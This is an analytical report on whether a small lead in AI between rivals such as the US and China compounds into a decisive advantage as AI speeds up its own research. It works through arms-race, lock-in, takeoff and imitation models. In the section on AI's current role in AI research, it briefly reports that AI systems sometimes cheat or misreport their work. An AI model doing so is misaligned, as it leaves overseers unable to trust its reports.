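# Whether two rivals in AI can stay level when AI speeds up its own progress

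## What makes a balance between two rivals stable or unstable

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the research and engineering that produces their successors. A developer with better AI may therefore improve faster, so a small lead could widen on its own. The usual example is the rivalry between the United States and China, but competition between companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raises the same problem. The leader is the rival with more capable AI, the follower is the rival with less capable AI, and parity means that the two are equally capable. Either country could be the leader.

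The question of what happens to two evenly matched rivals after a small disturbance is much older than AI. Most of the mathematics comes from research on arms races and from economists' work on competing technologies.

### One equation for the gap

Let D be the gap between the two rivals: zero at parity, positive when the first is ahead, negative when the second is. The simplest account of its movement makes its rate of change proportional to its size:

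dD/dt = sD

The solution is D(t) = D₀eˢᵗ, where D₀ is the gap at the start. If D₀ is zero, D stays at zero whatever the value of s, so parity is always an equilibrium. If something disturbs parity, such as a lucky discovery on one side, the resulting lead fades when s is negative and grows by the same proportion in every period when s is positive, even without further luck. Parity is therefore an unstable equilibrium when s is positive. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, compares markets of this kind to a pencil balanced on its point.

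*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses equations of this type to model two AI blocs. A coefficient of −0.14 per year means the technology gap halves about every five years. If the coefficient is +0.14 instead, the gap doubles about every five years, so a gap of 2 units grows to about 32 in twenty years.

A balance can be stable without being equal. Suppose one side has a permanent advantage, such as more researchers, which adds a constant amount φ to the gap D each year. The equation becomes dD/dt = φ + sD, and when s is negative the gap settles at φ/|s| instead of zero, so the leader stays ahead by a fixed distance. Sytsma distinguishes a head start, which is where the rivals begin, from lasting dominance, which comes from the feedback in the system, and adds that even a large head start fades in a stable system once its source is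 gone.

Real rivalries also involve several gaps at once (in technology, in how widely each side uses it, and in hardware), and each gap can affect the others. In Sytsma's model, two gaps that would each close on their own can both grow if wide use of AI improves the technology and better technology spreads its use quickly enough. The single number s summarizes all these gaps and their interactions, and it can change over time.

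### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, began to write equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms race model has three ingredients, which Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out. Each side adds arms in response to the other's stock. The burden of its own stock slows it down. A constant "grievance" term covers hostility that has nothing to do with weapons. For two identical rivals with stocks x and y, reaction a, burden m and grievance g:

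dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = ax − my + g

Adding the two equations gives the movement of the total, and subtracting the second from the first gives the movement of the difference:

d(x + y)/dt = (a − m)(x + y) + 2g

d(x − y)/dt = −(a + m)(x − y)

The total grows without limit if the reaction is stronger than the burden. People remember Richardson for this result, and Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reproduces a version of it for two defence budgets. The difference between the rivals always shrinks, even while their arsenals grow without limit, because a and m are both positive and so s = −(a + m) is negative.

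With a = 0.3 and m = 0.1 per year, no grievance, and starting stocks of 110 and 100, the total grows from 210 to about 571 in five years, while the difference shrinks from 10 to about 1.4. The two sides then hold roughly 286 and 285. Together they have nearly tripled their weapons, and they are closer to parity than when they began.

The side with more weapons adds fewer because it faces the smaller threat and carries the heavier burden. If the two sides differ, they may not end up equal. For instance, a side with a stronger grievance stays ahead by a fixed amount, but being ahead doesn't help either side get further ahead.

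Richardson's equations are not a very reliable description of real arms races. Richardson tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 and took the exponential growth he found as support. Smith points out that domestic causes alone, such as pressure from arms industries, would produce the same curve even if neither side reacted to the other. Later statistical work found little evidence of stable Richardson equations in military spending. India and Pakistan came closer than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson himself described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". This report uses them more narrowly, to show which terms pull rivals together.

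In AI, the burden term −mx may have the opposite sign. A large stock of tanks makes it harder for a country to add more, whereas a capable AI system helps its owner build a more capable one. If a self-feedback term +bx replaces −mx, and likewise for y, the difference between x and y changes at the rate b − a. Parity is then stable only while each side's response to the other outweighs the growth it gets from its own stock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of computer chips that could enforce agreements between states, warns that strong feedback loops of this kind in AI could rapidly alter the balance of power.

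### Why unequal nuclear arsenals can balance

The benefit a state gets from nuclear weapons is limited, as is the speed at which it can build them. Once a state can absorb a first strike and still destroy its attacker's cities, further warheads add little.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the value of extra warheads levels off. Suppose each warhead has a 5 per cent chance of surviving an attack and reaching its target, independently of the others. With 100 warheads, the chance that at least one gets through is already 99.4 per cent. A second hundred raises it to 99.997 per cent. A state with 200 warheads and a state with 2,000 can therefore deter each other. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. An attacker that could find all the submarines, or a defence that could stop every missile of a given type, would defeat many warheads for the same reason, and the calculation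 would no longer hold.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, describes the Chinese concept of "asymmetric strategic stability", a balance between unequal forces that rests on mutual vulnerability. Brito and Intriligator reached a related result decades earlier in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (1974). They valued weapons by their use in a modelled nuclear war and found a level of armaments at which the race settles. They later argued that some arms races lead to peace. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, objects that this result depends on doubtful assumptions about when a state would launch or refrain from a nuclear attack.

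AI has no obvious equivalent point of "enough". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon. A state whose AI is good enough for one purpose can still gain from better AI in medicine, manufacturing, code-breaking or research. Nuclear deterrence might still restrain an AI leader, regardless of the AI balance.

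### Increasing returns and lock-in

An activity has increasing returns when each additional unit of input yields more than the last. In *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, Brito and Intriligator (1999) argued that weapons built on electronics and software have this property. They proposed replacing Richardson's model, which assumes constant or diminishing returns. In their new model, an arms race can have several stable equilibria, some better for both sides than others.

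The best-known treatment is by the economist W. Brian Arthur, who studied how one of two competing technologies takes over a market. He started from a problem that Alfred Marshall had left open a century earlier. If several firms all have costs that fall as they grow, one eventually prevails, but economists could not predict from theory which one. In the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adopters arrive in random order and choose between technologies that improve with use.

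In a simple example, half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each buyer values the preferred technology at 10 and the other at 6.5, and every earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first everyone buys what they prefer, and the difference in sales rises and falls at random. But once A is four sales ahead, even a buyer who prefers B does better with A (6.5 plus 4 is more than 10). From then on everyone buys A, so the market is locked in. From an even start, each technology has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of two sales, which can arise just from the order in which buyers arrive, raises A's chance to 75 per cent. If each earlier buyer *lowered* a technology's value by 1 instead, as happens when the technology uses up a scarce input, buyers would switch to whichever technology was behind and the market would split evenly.

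Arthur argued that under increasing returns, it is hard for a government to preserve a balance by subsidising the side that has fallen behind. A small subsidy does not revive that side, while a large one tips the market in its favour and drives out the former leader.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that lock-in to a worse technology requires unusually short-sighted people. If buyers can foresee which technology will be better at scale, they can choose it from the start, and an owner of the better technology can subsidise early buyers and recover the money later. Their history of the video recorder also counts against any simple rule that the first mover wins. Sony's Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years, but the rival VHS format arrived in 1977 with a longer recording time and was outselling it within months.

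Both points carry over to AI, with some changes. A government that sees a lead about to compound can spend heavily before it does, which Arthur's passive buyers cannot. The leader can also see this coming and spend to keep its lead. Both rivals can become far more capable at the same time, since they are not dividing a fixed number of customers, so a follower can improve very fast and still fall behind the leader.

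### Capability gap and calendar lag

Because of that last possibility, it is important to specify how a lead is measured. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's AI is on a given date, usually expressed as a ratio or the logarithm of a ratio. The calendar lag is the time since the leader's AI was as capable as the follower's is now. People often switch between these measures without noticing, but the two can change quite differently when progress accelerates.

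If capability doubles every year and the follower is six months behind, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If progress then speeds up until capability doubles every month, and the follower is still six months behind, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. At a steady growth rate g, the logarithm of this ratio is g multiplied by the lag in years, so the capability gap grows when g rises, even if the lag stays the same.

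*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, defines both the lag in time and the gap in capability, and its illustrative scenario shows how much they can diverge. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every domain. The leader takes 18 months to reach 1, and about 15 of those months to reach 0.5. At the start, a six-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 0.058. A rival that stayed exactly six months behind on the same path would still be below 0.5 when the leader reached 1, so the gap would have grown more than eightfold. Gan also distinguishes the lag from the time a follower would need to catch a leader that stopped. In the same scenario, catching up would take twelve months, twice the lag, because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less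 to learn as it gets closer.

For AI, it also matters that the simple result b − a describes the absolute difference between the rivals, because other measures of the gap can behave differently. If each side's growth is proportional to its own capability, and neither learns from the other, both grow at the same percentage rate. The absolute difference then widens while the ratio and the lag stay constant. The ratio widens only if the more capable side grows at a higher percentage rate. If growth is dx/dt = bxᵖ, where x is capability and p is the feedback exponent, the percentage rate is bxᵖ⁻¹, which rises with capability only if p is above 1. At p = 1, the ratio stays constant, so s for the logarithmic gap is zero.

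### How AI already contributes to AI research

Some of this feedback already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The best systems now finish research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas the best systems in 2023 managed only tasks that take a few seconds. But they sometimes cheat, misreport their work or fail at debugging that an experienced researcher can do. A large share of AI-written code also does not translate directly into a large value of p. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026)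 models the loop as one in which existing AI helps further research, each further improvement is harder to make, and gains feed back into research only after a delay. Researchers are still measuring how strong the feedback is in practice, and they disagree about it.

### Three views of the outcome

The first view is that AI's contribution to its own progress makes s positive, so a small lead grows until the follower cannot recover. The second is that leads shrink because followers imitate, invest and profit from what the leader has already discovered, which keeps s negative. The third is that either outcome is possible, and the sign of s depends on whether the feedback or the follower's ability to catch up is stronger at the time.

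## The view that a small lead compounds until it is decisive

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument depends on repetition, with the first machine building a second that is better at building a third. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in *All quotes from Irving John Good*, organism.earth).

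He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't by itself damage the argument. More importantly here, Good compared machines with people, not with rival machines, and didn't say how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to build. The compounding view adds that each round of improvement is large and quick enough for whoever starts first to pull further away from a rival who goes through the same process slightly later. Ord briefly lists this among several dangers of self-improvement, which he says would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and so make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

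### Takeoff and the distance between projects

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end point of this process a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. A leader could have such an advantage and choose not to use it.

In Bostrom's analysis, whether any project gains a decisive lead depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how far the leading project is ahead of the next. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it lasts days or weeks and the follower is months behind, the leader completes its takeoff before the follower's begins. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it together and none gets overwhelmingly far ahead.

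To estimate typical lags, Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second country tested a fission bomb about 49 months after the first. The lag was about four months for satellites and for intercontinental missiles, and about 60 months for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. So a takeoff lasting months or a few years might or might not give the leader a decisive advantage.

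In that middle range, the outcome depends on when the acceleration comes. Bostrom defines the crossover as the point at which an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than all outside effort does. Suppose that takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it, and that the follower is six months behind. The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader completes the explosive growth that follows the crossover while the follower is still three months short of its own crossover.

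Before the crossover, the leader has much less of an edge. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, noted that most of the improvement in that period comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore probably improving about as fast as the leader. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the same discussion that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. This is a strong objection to the idea that one company could overtake everyone else, but it is weaker for the United States and China, which already have large economies and armies.

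### The growth rate of the gap

The calculations from here on are this report's own arithmetic, but they start from the growth equation with the feedback exponent p, which Ord also discusses:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

Here A is capability, and k covers everything else that affects the speed of research, such as compute and staff. (Ord writes r for p.) Growth is exponential if p is 1, slower than exponential if p is between 0 and 1, and faster than exponential if p is above 1.

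Ord uses a standard model from growth economics to show that p can exceed 1 even if new ideas get harder to find. In the model, λ measures how much additional researchers help once some of their work overlaps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, and more efficient AI means more AI researchers on the same chips, then p = 1 + λ − β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, p is 1.2, because the larger workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

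Now take two rivals that follow the same equation, with the leader at x and the follower at y. Their proportional growth rates are kxᵖ⁻¹ and kyᵖ⁻¹. Call the follower's rate g. The logarithmic capability gap is G = ln(x/y), and it changes at the difference between the two rates:

dG/dt = kxᵖ⁻¹ − kyᵖ⁻¹

Since x = yeᴳ, this is the same as

dG/dt = g(e⁽ᵖ⁻¹⁾ᴳ − 1)

Near parity G is small, and the expression in brackets is then approximately (p − 1)G. So

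dG/dt ≈ (p − 1)gG

In the general equation for a gap, s is therefore (p − 1)g. Parity is unstable if p is above 1. The logarithmic gap shrinks if p is below 1 and stays constant if p is exactly 1.

The formula also shows that a lead compounds faster when overall progress is faster. If capability doubles every year and p is 1.5, a small logarithmic gap doubles in about two years. If capability doubles every month, the same gap doubles in about two months.

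The size of p matters a great deal, not only whether it is above 1. Suppose the leader starts 10 per cent ahead and the follower's capability then grows tenfold. With p at 1.2, the lead widens only to 16 per cent. With p at 1.5 it reaches 37 per cent, and with p at 2 the leader is 11 times as capable as the follower. With p at 0.5, the lead shrinks to 3 per cent. If p is only slightly above 1, parity is mathematically unstable, but a small lead becomes a large one only after an enormous amount of progress.

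### A lead that compounds in capability but not in months

The case p = 2 can be worked out exactly. Let k be 1, and let the leader start at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0. The solutions are

x(t) = 1/(1/1.1 − t) and y(t) = 1/(1 − t)

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 2.44 | 2.00 | 1.22 | 0.091 |
| 0.8 | 9.17 | 5.00 | 1.83 | 0.091 |
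| 0.9 | 110 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 0.091 |

The ratio rises from 1.10 to 11, with most of the increase in the last tenth of the period, but the calendar lag stays the same. Both rivals move along the same curve, and the follower reaches each point 0.091 units of time after the leader, or 33 days if the unit is a year.

So the lead grows in capability even though the lag in months stays the same. Someone who tracked only the lag would see no change while the leader went from slightly better to 11 times better. An observed lag of a few months, steady over several years, therefore cannot refute the compounding view by itself, because the capability gap also depends on the speed of progress.

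If the equation held without limit, the leader would reach infinite capability at time 0.909 and the follower at time 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. Each round of improvement takes some minimum time, because someone has to train a model or run an experiment. Growth to infinity by a fixed date would require that time to shrink towards zero. He thinks it more plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but constant exponential rate, and finally level off near some ceiling.

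A leader on this path has a large advantage only for a while. If the follower is again always six months behind, the leader is 64 times as capable once capability doubles every month, and the ratio stays at 64 for as long as the monthly doubling lasts. The ratio starts to fall when the leader reaches the ceiling, and it returns to 1 six months later if both rivals face the same ceiling. The lead is decisive only if the leader uses it in the meantime to do something lasting, as Bostrom's leader does by disabling the competing projects.

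### Kokotajlo's argument for gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain such an advantage even if AI develops gradually. Many people who expect gradual development have taken it as a reason to expect several roughly equal powers. Kokotajlo assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a description he took from Christiano, and put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

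Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and fighter aircraft improved so quickly that new ones could easily defeat those built thirty years earlier. He concluded that since the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world, though no country ever had such a lead. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of progress takes between about four months and three years, and technology projects today quite often have leads of that size.

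Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the objection that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project makes some discoveries public and keeps others private. Every project can use the public ones, so the project with the most private discoveries is ahead, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries. This lead lets it make new discoveries slightly faster than the next project, and it keeps those private too.

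A small lead can become decisive only if the leader keeps its secrets long enough. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home but failed because spies and entrepreneurs carried blueprints and expertise abroad. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could do better, since it is much smaller than a national economy and has to keep its secrets for years rather than decades. He also argued that human spies and leakers would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States.

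In his illustrative scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and leaks, spying and sales shrink a one-year lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years, which reaches the thirty-year mark only towards the upper end.

### Acceleration that both sides share

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in private discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader holds 90 discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a year. The leader is then about eleven months ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, the same 90 discoveries put it only 33 days ahead. To stay eleven months ahead, the leader would need 900 of them.

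If every project kept all its discoveries private, the lag would hold steady, as it does in the p = 2 example. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas came from public research, most of the acceleration would benefit both sides equally. The lead would grow slightly when measured in discoveries but shrink sharply when measured in time. Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument for this reason and wrote that distributed progress is a strong force against any single project becoming dominant. He still thought a company could become dominant if it did perhaps 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

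A reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo agreed that it might. This matters because he also argues that the lead needed for dominance gets shorter as progress speeds up. If progress becomes twice as fast, a lag that falls from twelve months to six is no less dangerous.

Growth in compute has a similar effect. Suppose p is still 2 and the rivals start at 1.1 and 1.0, but both double their compute at time 0.5, which doubles k. The follower now reaches a capability of 5 at time 0.65 instead of 0.8. The leader is then at 9.17, as before, so the ratio is again 1.83. But the calendar lag is only 0.045 years, or about 17 days, because each side makes the same gain in half the time. The ratio keeps growing after that. If both rivals add compute at the same pace, the lag in months can shrink year after year while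 the capability gap grows.

If p were exactly 1, the lag would shrink in the same way but the ratio would stay constant. The lag in months alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the lead is compounding.

### What has to be true

All these calculations give the two rivals the same equation. If the follower has a larger k, because it has more compute or better researchers, it can overcome the leader's head start, so compounding doesn't guarantee that today's leader will stay ahead. In the p = 2 example, a follower with k at 1.2 draws level at time 0.45, and the feedback then widens its lead. Any k above 1.1 would eventually be enough, since a 10 per cent advantage in k counts for as much as a 10 per cent lead in capability.

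The equations also leave out copying. Bostrom suggested that copying could become harder as the gap grows, because a follower that is far enough behind may not understand the leader's methods or may lack the equipment to use them. And if AI systems do the research, a rival has fewer employees to bribe or hire away. But a follower with capable AI of its own could use it to work out what the leader has done, so copying might speed up along with research. Chan and colleagues list the spread of technology among the things that could preserve the balance between states during an intelligence explosion.

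The leader must also keep its best models for its own research. If it sells access to them, the follower can do research with nearly the same tools, and the difference in growth rates that makes the lead compound mostly disappears. Keeping them private means giving up sales that could pay for more research. Kokotajlo thought investors or governments would cover the lost revenue, and gave the example of DeepMind, which in 2019 had never made a profit and was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. The more money the leader could make by selling access, the harder it would be to keep the models private without government funding.

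The value of p also depends on how "capability" is measured. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a player's underlying strength. Chess programs' ratings have risen at a steady rate, so their strength has grown exponentially. If we measure strength, p is 1, and a rival that is always a year behind is always weaker by the same factor. If we measure the same programs by rating, p is 0 and the ratio between the two ratings approaches 1. We therefore learn little about a rivalry from a claim that p is above 1 until someone specifies the scale and shows that it corresponds to something useful, such as research output or military power.

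### Who holds the view today

Chan and colleagues (2026) write that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They consider the effects uncertain and present this as a possibility serious enough to prepare for, not as a forecast. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, so people at three of the leading American developers accept that a small lead could become decisive.

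In an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz traces the rise of the idea in American policy debate to two essays from 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer AI's benefits to countries that support the coalition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Late in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

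Recommending a race does not show that leads compound, and Mateusz doubts that the United States could gain a decisive advantage soon enough to justify racing. No one knows what self-improvement requires or how far it can go, and much stronger powers have often failed to defeat weaker opponents, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Mateusz also found that, as of early 2025, the Chinese Communist Party had not said whether it would pursue AI to gain such an advantage, and seemed mostly interested in particular applications.

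Not everyone who takes the compounding argument seriously wants to race. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, and his co-authors wrote *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence. In it, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other, so that neither feels it has to race. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has interviewed him about the plan.

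## The view that imitation pulls rivals back together

In the equations for a compounding lead, each rival learns only from its own research. Real followers also learn from the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff, studying its products and avoiding its dead ends. If this is easy and quick enough, a follower can improve faster than the leader and shrink the lead, even though the leader makes most of the discoveries.

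### What copying costs

Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes the first attempt to measure the cost of copying directly. He and his co-workers collected figures from firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, a legal imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original and took about 70 per cent as long. For the 14 products that no one had imitated yet, the innovating firm gave an estimate. Patents gave limited protection, since rivals copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years.

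Copying costs varied widely around these averages. About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to develop, often because the innovator's long experience with related products had given it know-how that patents don't disclose. Training a large AI model also takes unpublished know-how, so an average from the chemical and machinery industries is only a rough guide.

A follower that copies faster than the leader invents still ends up behind. Suppose the leader releases a new generation of models every 12 months, and a follower 24 months behind needs 8.4 months to copy each one. The follower gains 3.6 months per generation at first. After five generations it is 8.4 months behind, and it stays there because it can't start copying a model before it exists.

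### Catch-up between countries

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote in the 1950s of the "advantages of backwardness". As Wolff explains it, advanced economies learn from one another, but those behind have more to learn from the leaders than the leaders do from them. *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) builds this advantage into a growth model. Discoveries in the leading economies drive long-run growth everywhere, and followers converge on the leaders because copying is cheaper than innovation "over some range". Copying tends to become more expensive, which slows the followers' growth.

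Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, found in a century of data that, among countries that had industrialised by the time he wrote, those with lower productivity tended to grow faster. But the effect was strong only in the first 25 years after the Second World War. His choice of countries also favours the theory, because it leaves out those that never industrialised. Over roughly the same period, the gap between the richest and poorest countries grew to several times its size.

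The United States and China both have large research systems and modern industries, so they are closer to Abramovitz's group than to the countries that fell behind. Speed is a bigger problem for the comparison, because post-war catch-up took decades, while an AI leader might need its advantage for only a year or two.

### Starting from the leader's latest model

The economist Parker Whitfill applied the idea to AI that helps build its own successor. Suppose OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could take GPT-8 and use it to train GPT-9. It would then be ahead, having spent far less on research because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. "Taking" GPT-8 could mean paying to use it as a researcher, training another model on its outputs, or stealing it.

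If imitation works, the feedback that is supposed to protect the leader also helps the follower. The better GPT-8 is at AI research, the more a rival gains by getting hold of it.

But OpenAI had GPT-8 first. If OpenAI needs six months to get from one generation to the next, and uses GPT-8 internally for two months before selling access, the follower has four months left to beat OpenAI to GPT-9. It must therefore work more than one and a half times as fast with the same tool. It might manage this by using the money it saved to buy more chips and hire more researchers. Without such an advantage, Whitfill's follower catches up cheaply but does not overtake OpenAI.

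The usual reply is that the leader won't let rivals have GPT-8. It could keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one, or sell narrow tools and finished products that AI made. It could also ration access, so that a rival could ask GPT-8 for advice but couldn't run thousands of copies as full-time researchers. Companies already restrict who may use their models. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to a US Senate committee, said that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities based in restricted regions such as China, wherever those companies operate.

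*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival AI firms whose internal progress becomes visible and profitable only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, but also makes the firm wait longer for its profits. Kokotajlo expected investors or governments to cover this cost of withholding.

Some broader evidence suggests that access to the best existing solution matters. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, including AI benchmarks, superconductors and Formula 1 racing. They explain the pattern of new records with a model in which people either start afresh or refine the current best solution one component at a time. After n attempts, the number of records grows roughly as n/ln n if people can refine the best solution, but only as ln n if every attempt starts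 afresh. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore multiplies the number of records by about 6.7 in the first case and by only 1.5 in the second. A follower without access to the leader's AI model isn't quite in the second case, because it can still refine its own best model.

Withholding a model also does not hide its existence. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a group that tracks trends in AI, points out that a breakthrough shows other developers what is possible, so they work hard to repeat it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1.

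Withholding AI models is also harder for a country than for a company. If OpenAI keeps GPT-8 to itself while Google sells something nearly as good, a Chinese developer still gets most of the benefit. To prevent this, all the leading American companies would have to withhold their best models at the same time, although each could earn more by selling while the others did not.

### A model of catching up

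Gan gives the imitation argument an exact form. The follower's capability rises at the speed

a + δG

where G is the capability gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps used a similar learning term for national economies in 1966. In the simplest version a is constant, so the follower's own research adds the same amount every month, while copying adds less as the gap closes.

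Suppose that the leader halts. The follower's whole speed then goes into closing the gap:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e⁻ᵟᵗ − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months. For example, let the gap be 10 units, the follower's own research 0.5 units a month, and δ 10 per cent a month. The follower starts at a speed of 1.5 units a month. At that speed it would cover the gap in 6.7 months, but it actually needs 11. The first half of the gap takes about four months and the second half about seven, because less and less is left to copy.

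If the leader keeps moving at a speed v, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = v − a − δG

and it stops changing at

G* = (v − a)/δ

This has the same form as the equation for a stable but unequal balance, dD/dt = φ + sD, with s equal to −δ and φ equal to v − a. Copying pulls the gap towards a resting point, and the difference in the two sides' own research decides how far from parity that point is. With the same numbers as before, a gap of 10 units develops as follows:

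| Leader's speed (units a month) | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | Closes after 11 months |
| 0.4 | Closes after 24 months, and the follower goes ahead |
| 0.5 | Shrinks towards zero but never quite closes |
| 1.0 | Shrinks to 5 |
| 1.5 | Stays at 10 |
| 3.0 | Grows to 25 |

When the leader's speed is 1.0, the follower starts out 50% faster than the leader but never catches up. The follower is sure to overtake eventually only if its own research is faster than the leader's, because the extra speed it gains from copying is temporary.

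In the two formulas, a leader that becomes secretive enough to halve δ doubles the resting gap if it keeps moving. If it halts, the added secrecy makes much less difference, because the follower has to close the last of the gap with its own research anyway. In Gan's full model, which lets research speed up over time, halving δ lengthens the time to catch a halted leader from 12 months to only 14.9 months.

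### Where the 81 per cent comes from

Gan sets the full model to match a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. This gives a δ of 10.6 per cent a month. At the start, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from copying and 19 per cent from its own research.

These two targets come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are the group's own judgements, and the 81 per cent is inferred from them, not measured.

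The inference rests on the ratio between the two numbers. In the constant-speed version, a follower that did not copy at all would catch a halted leader in exactly the length of its lag. If it takes longer than that, part of its earlier speed must have come from copying, which fades. With u standing for δG₀/a, the amount of copying relative to own research when the leader halts, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is

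(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

A ratio of 2 makes u about 3.9, so copying supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress, close to the figure in the full model. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, that share rises to 94 per cent with a lag of four months instead of six, and falls to 58 per cent with a lag of eight. Within the AI Futures Project's own range, then, the follower could get nearly all its progress from copying or make over 40 per cent of it independently.

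Gan's calculation is also somewhat circular. The AI Futures Project expected China to need about a year because much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms. The calculation converts that belief into a percentage but does not provide independent evidence for it.

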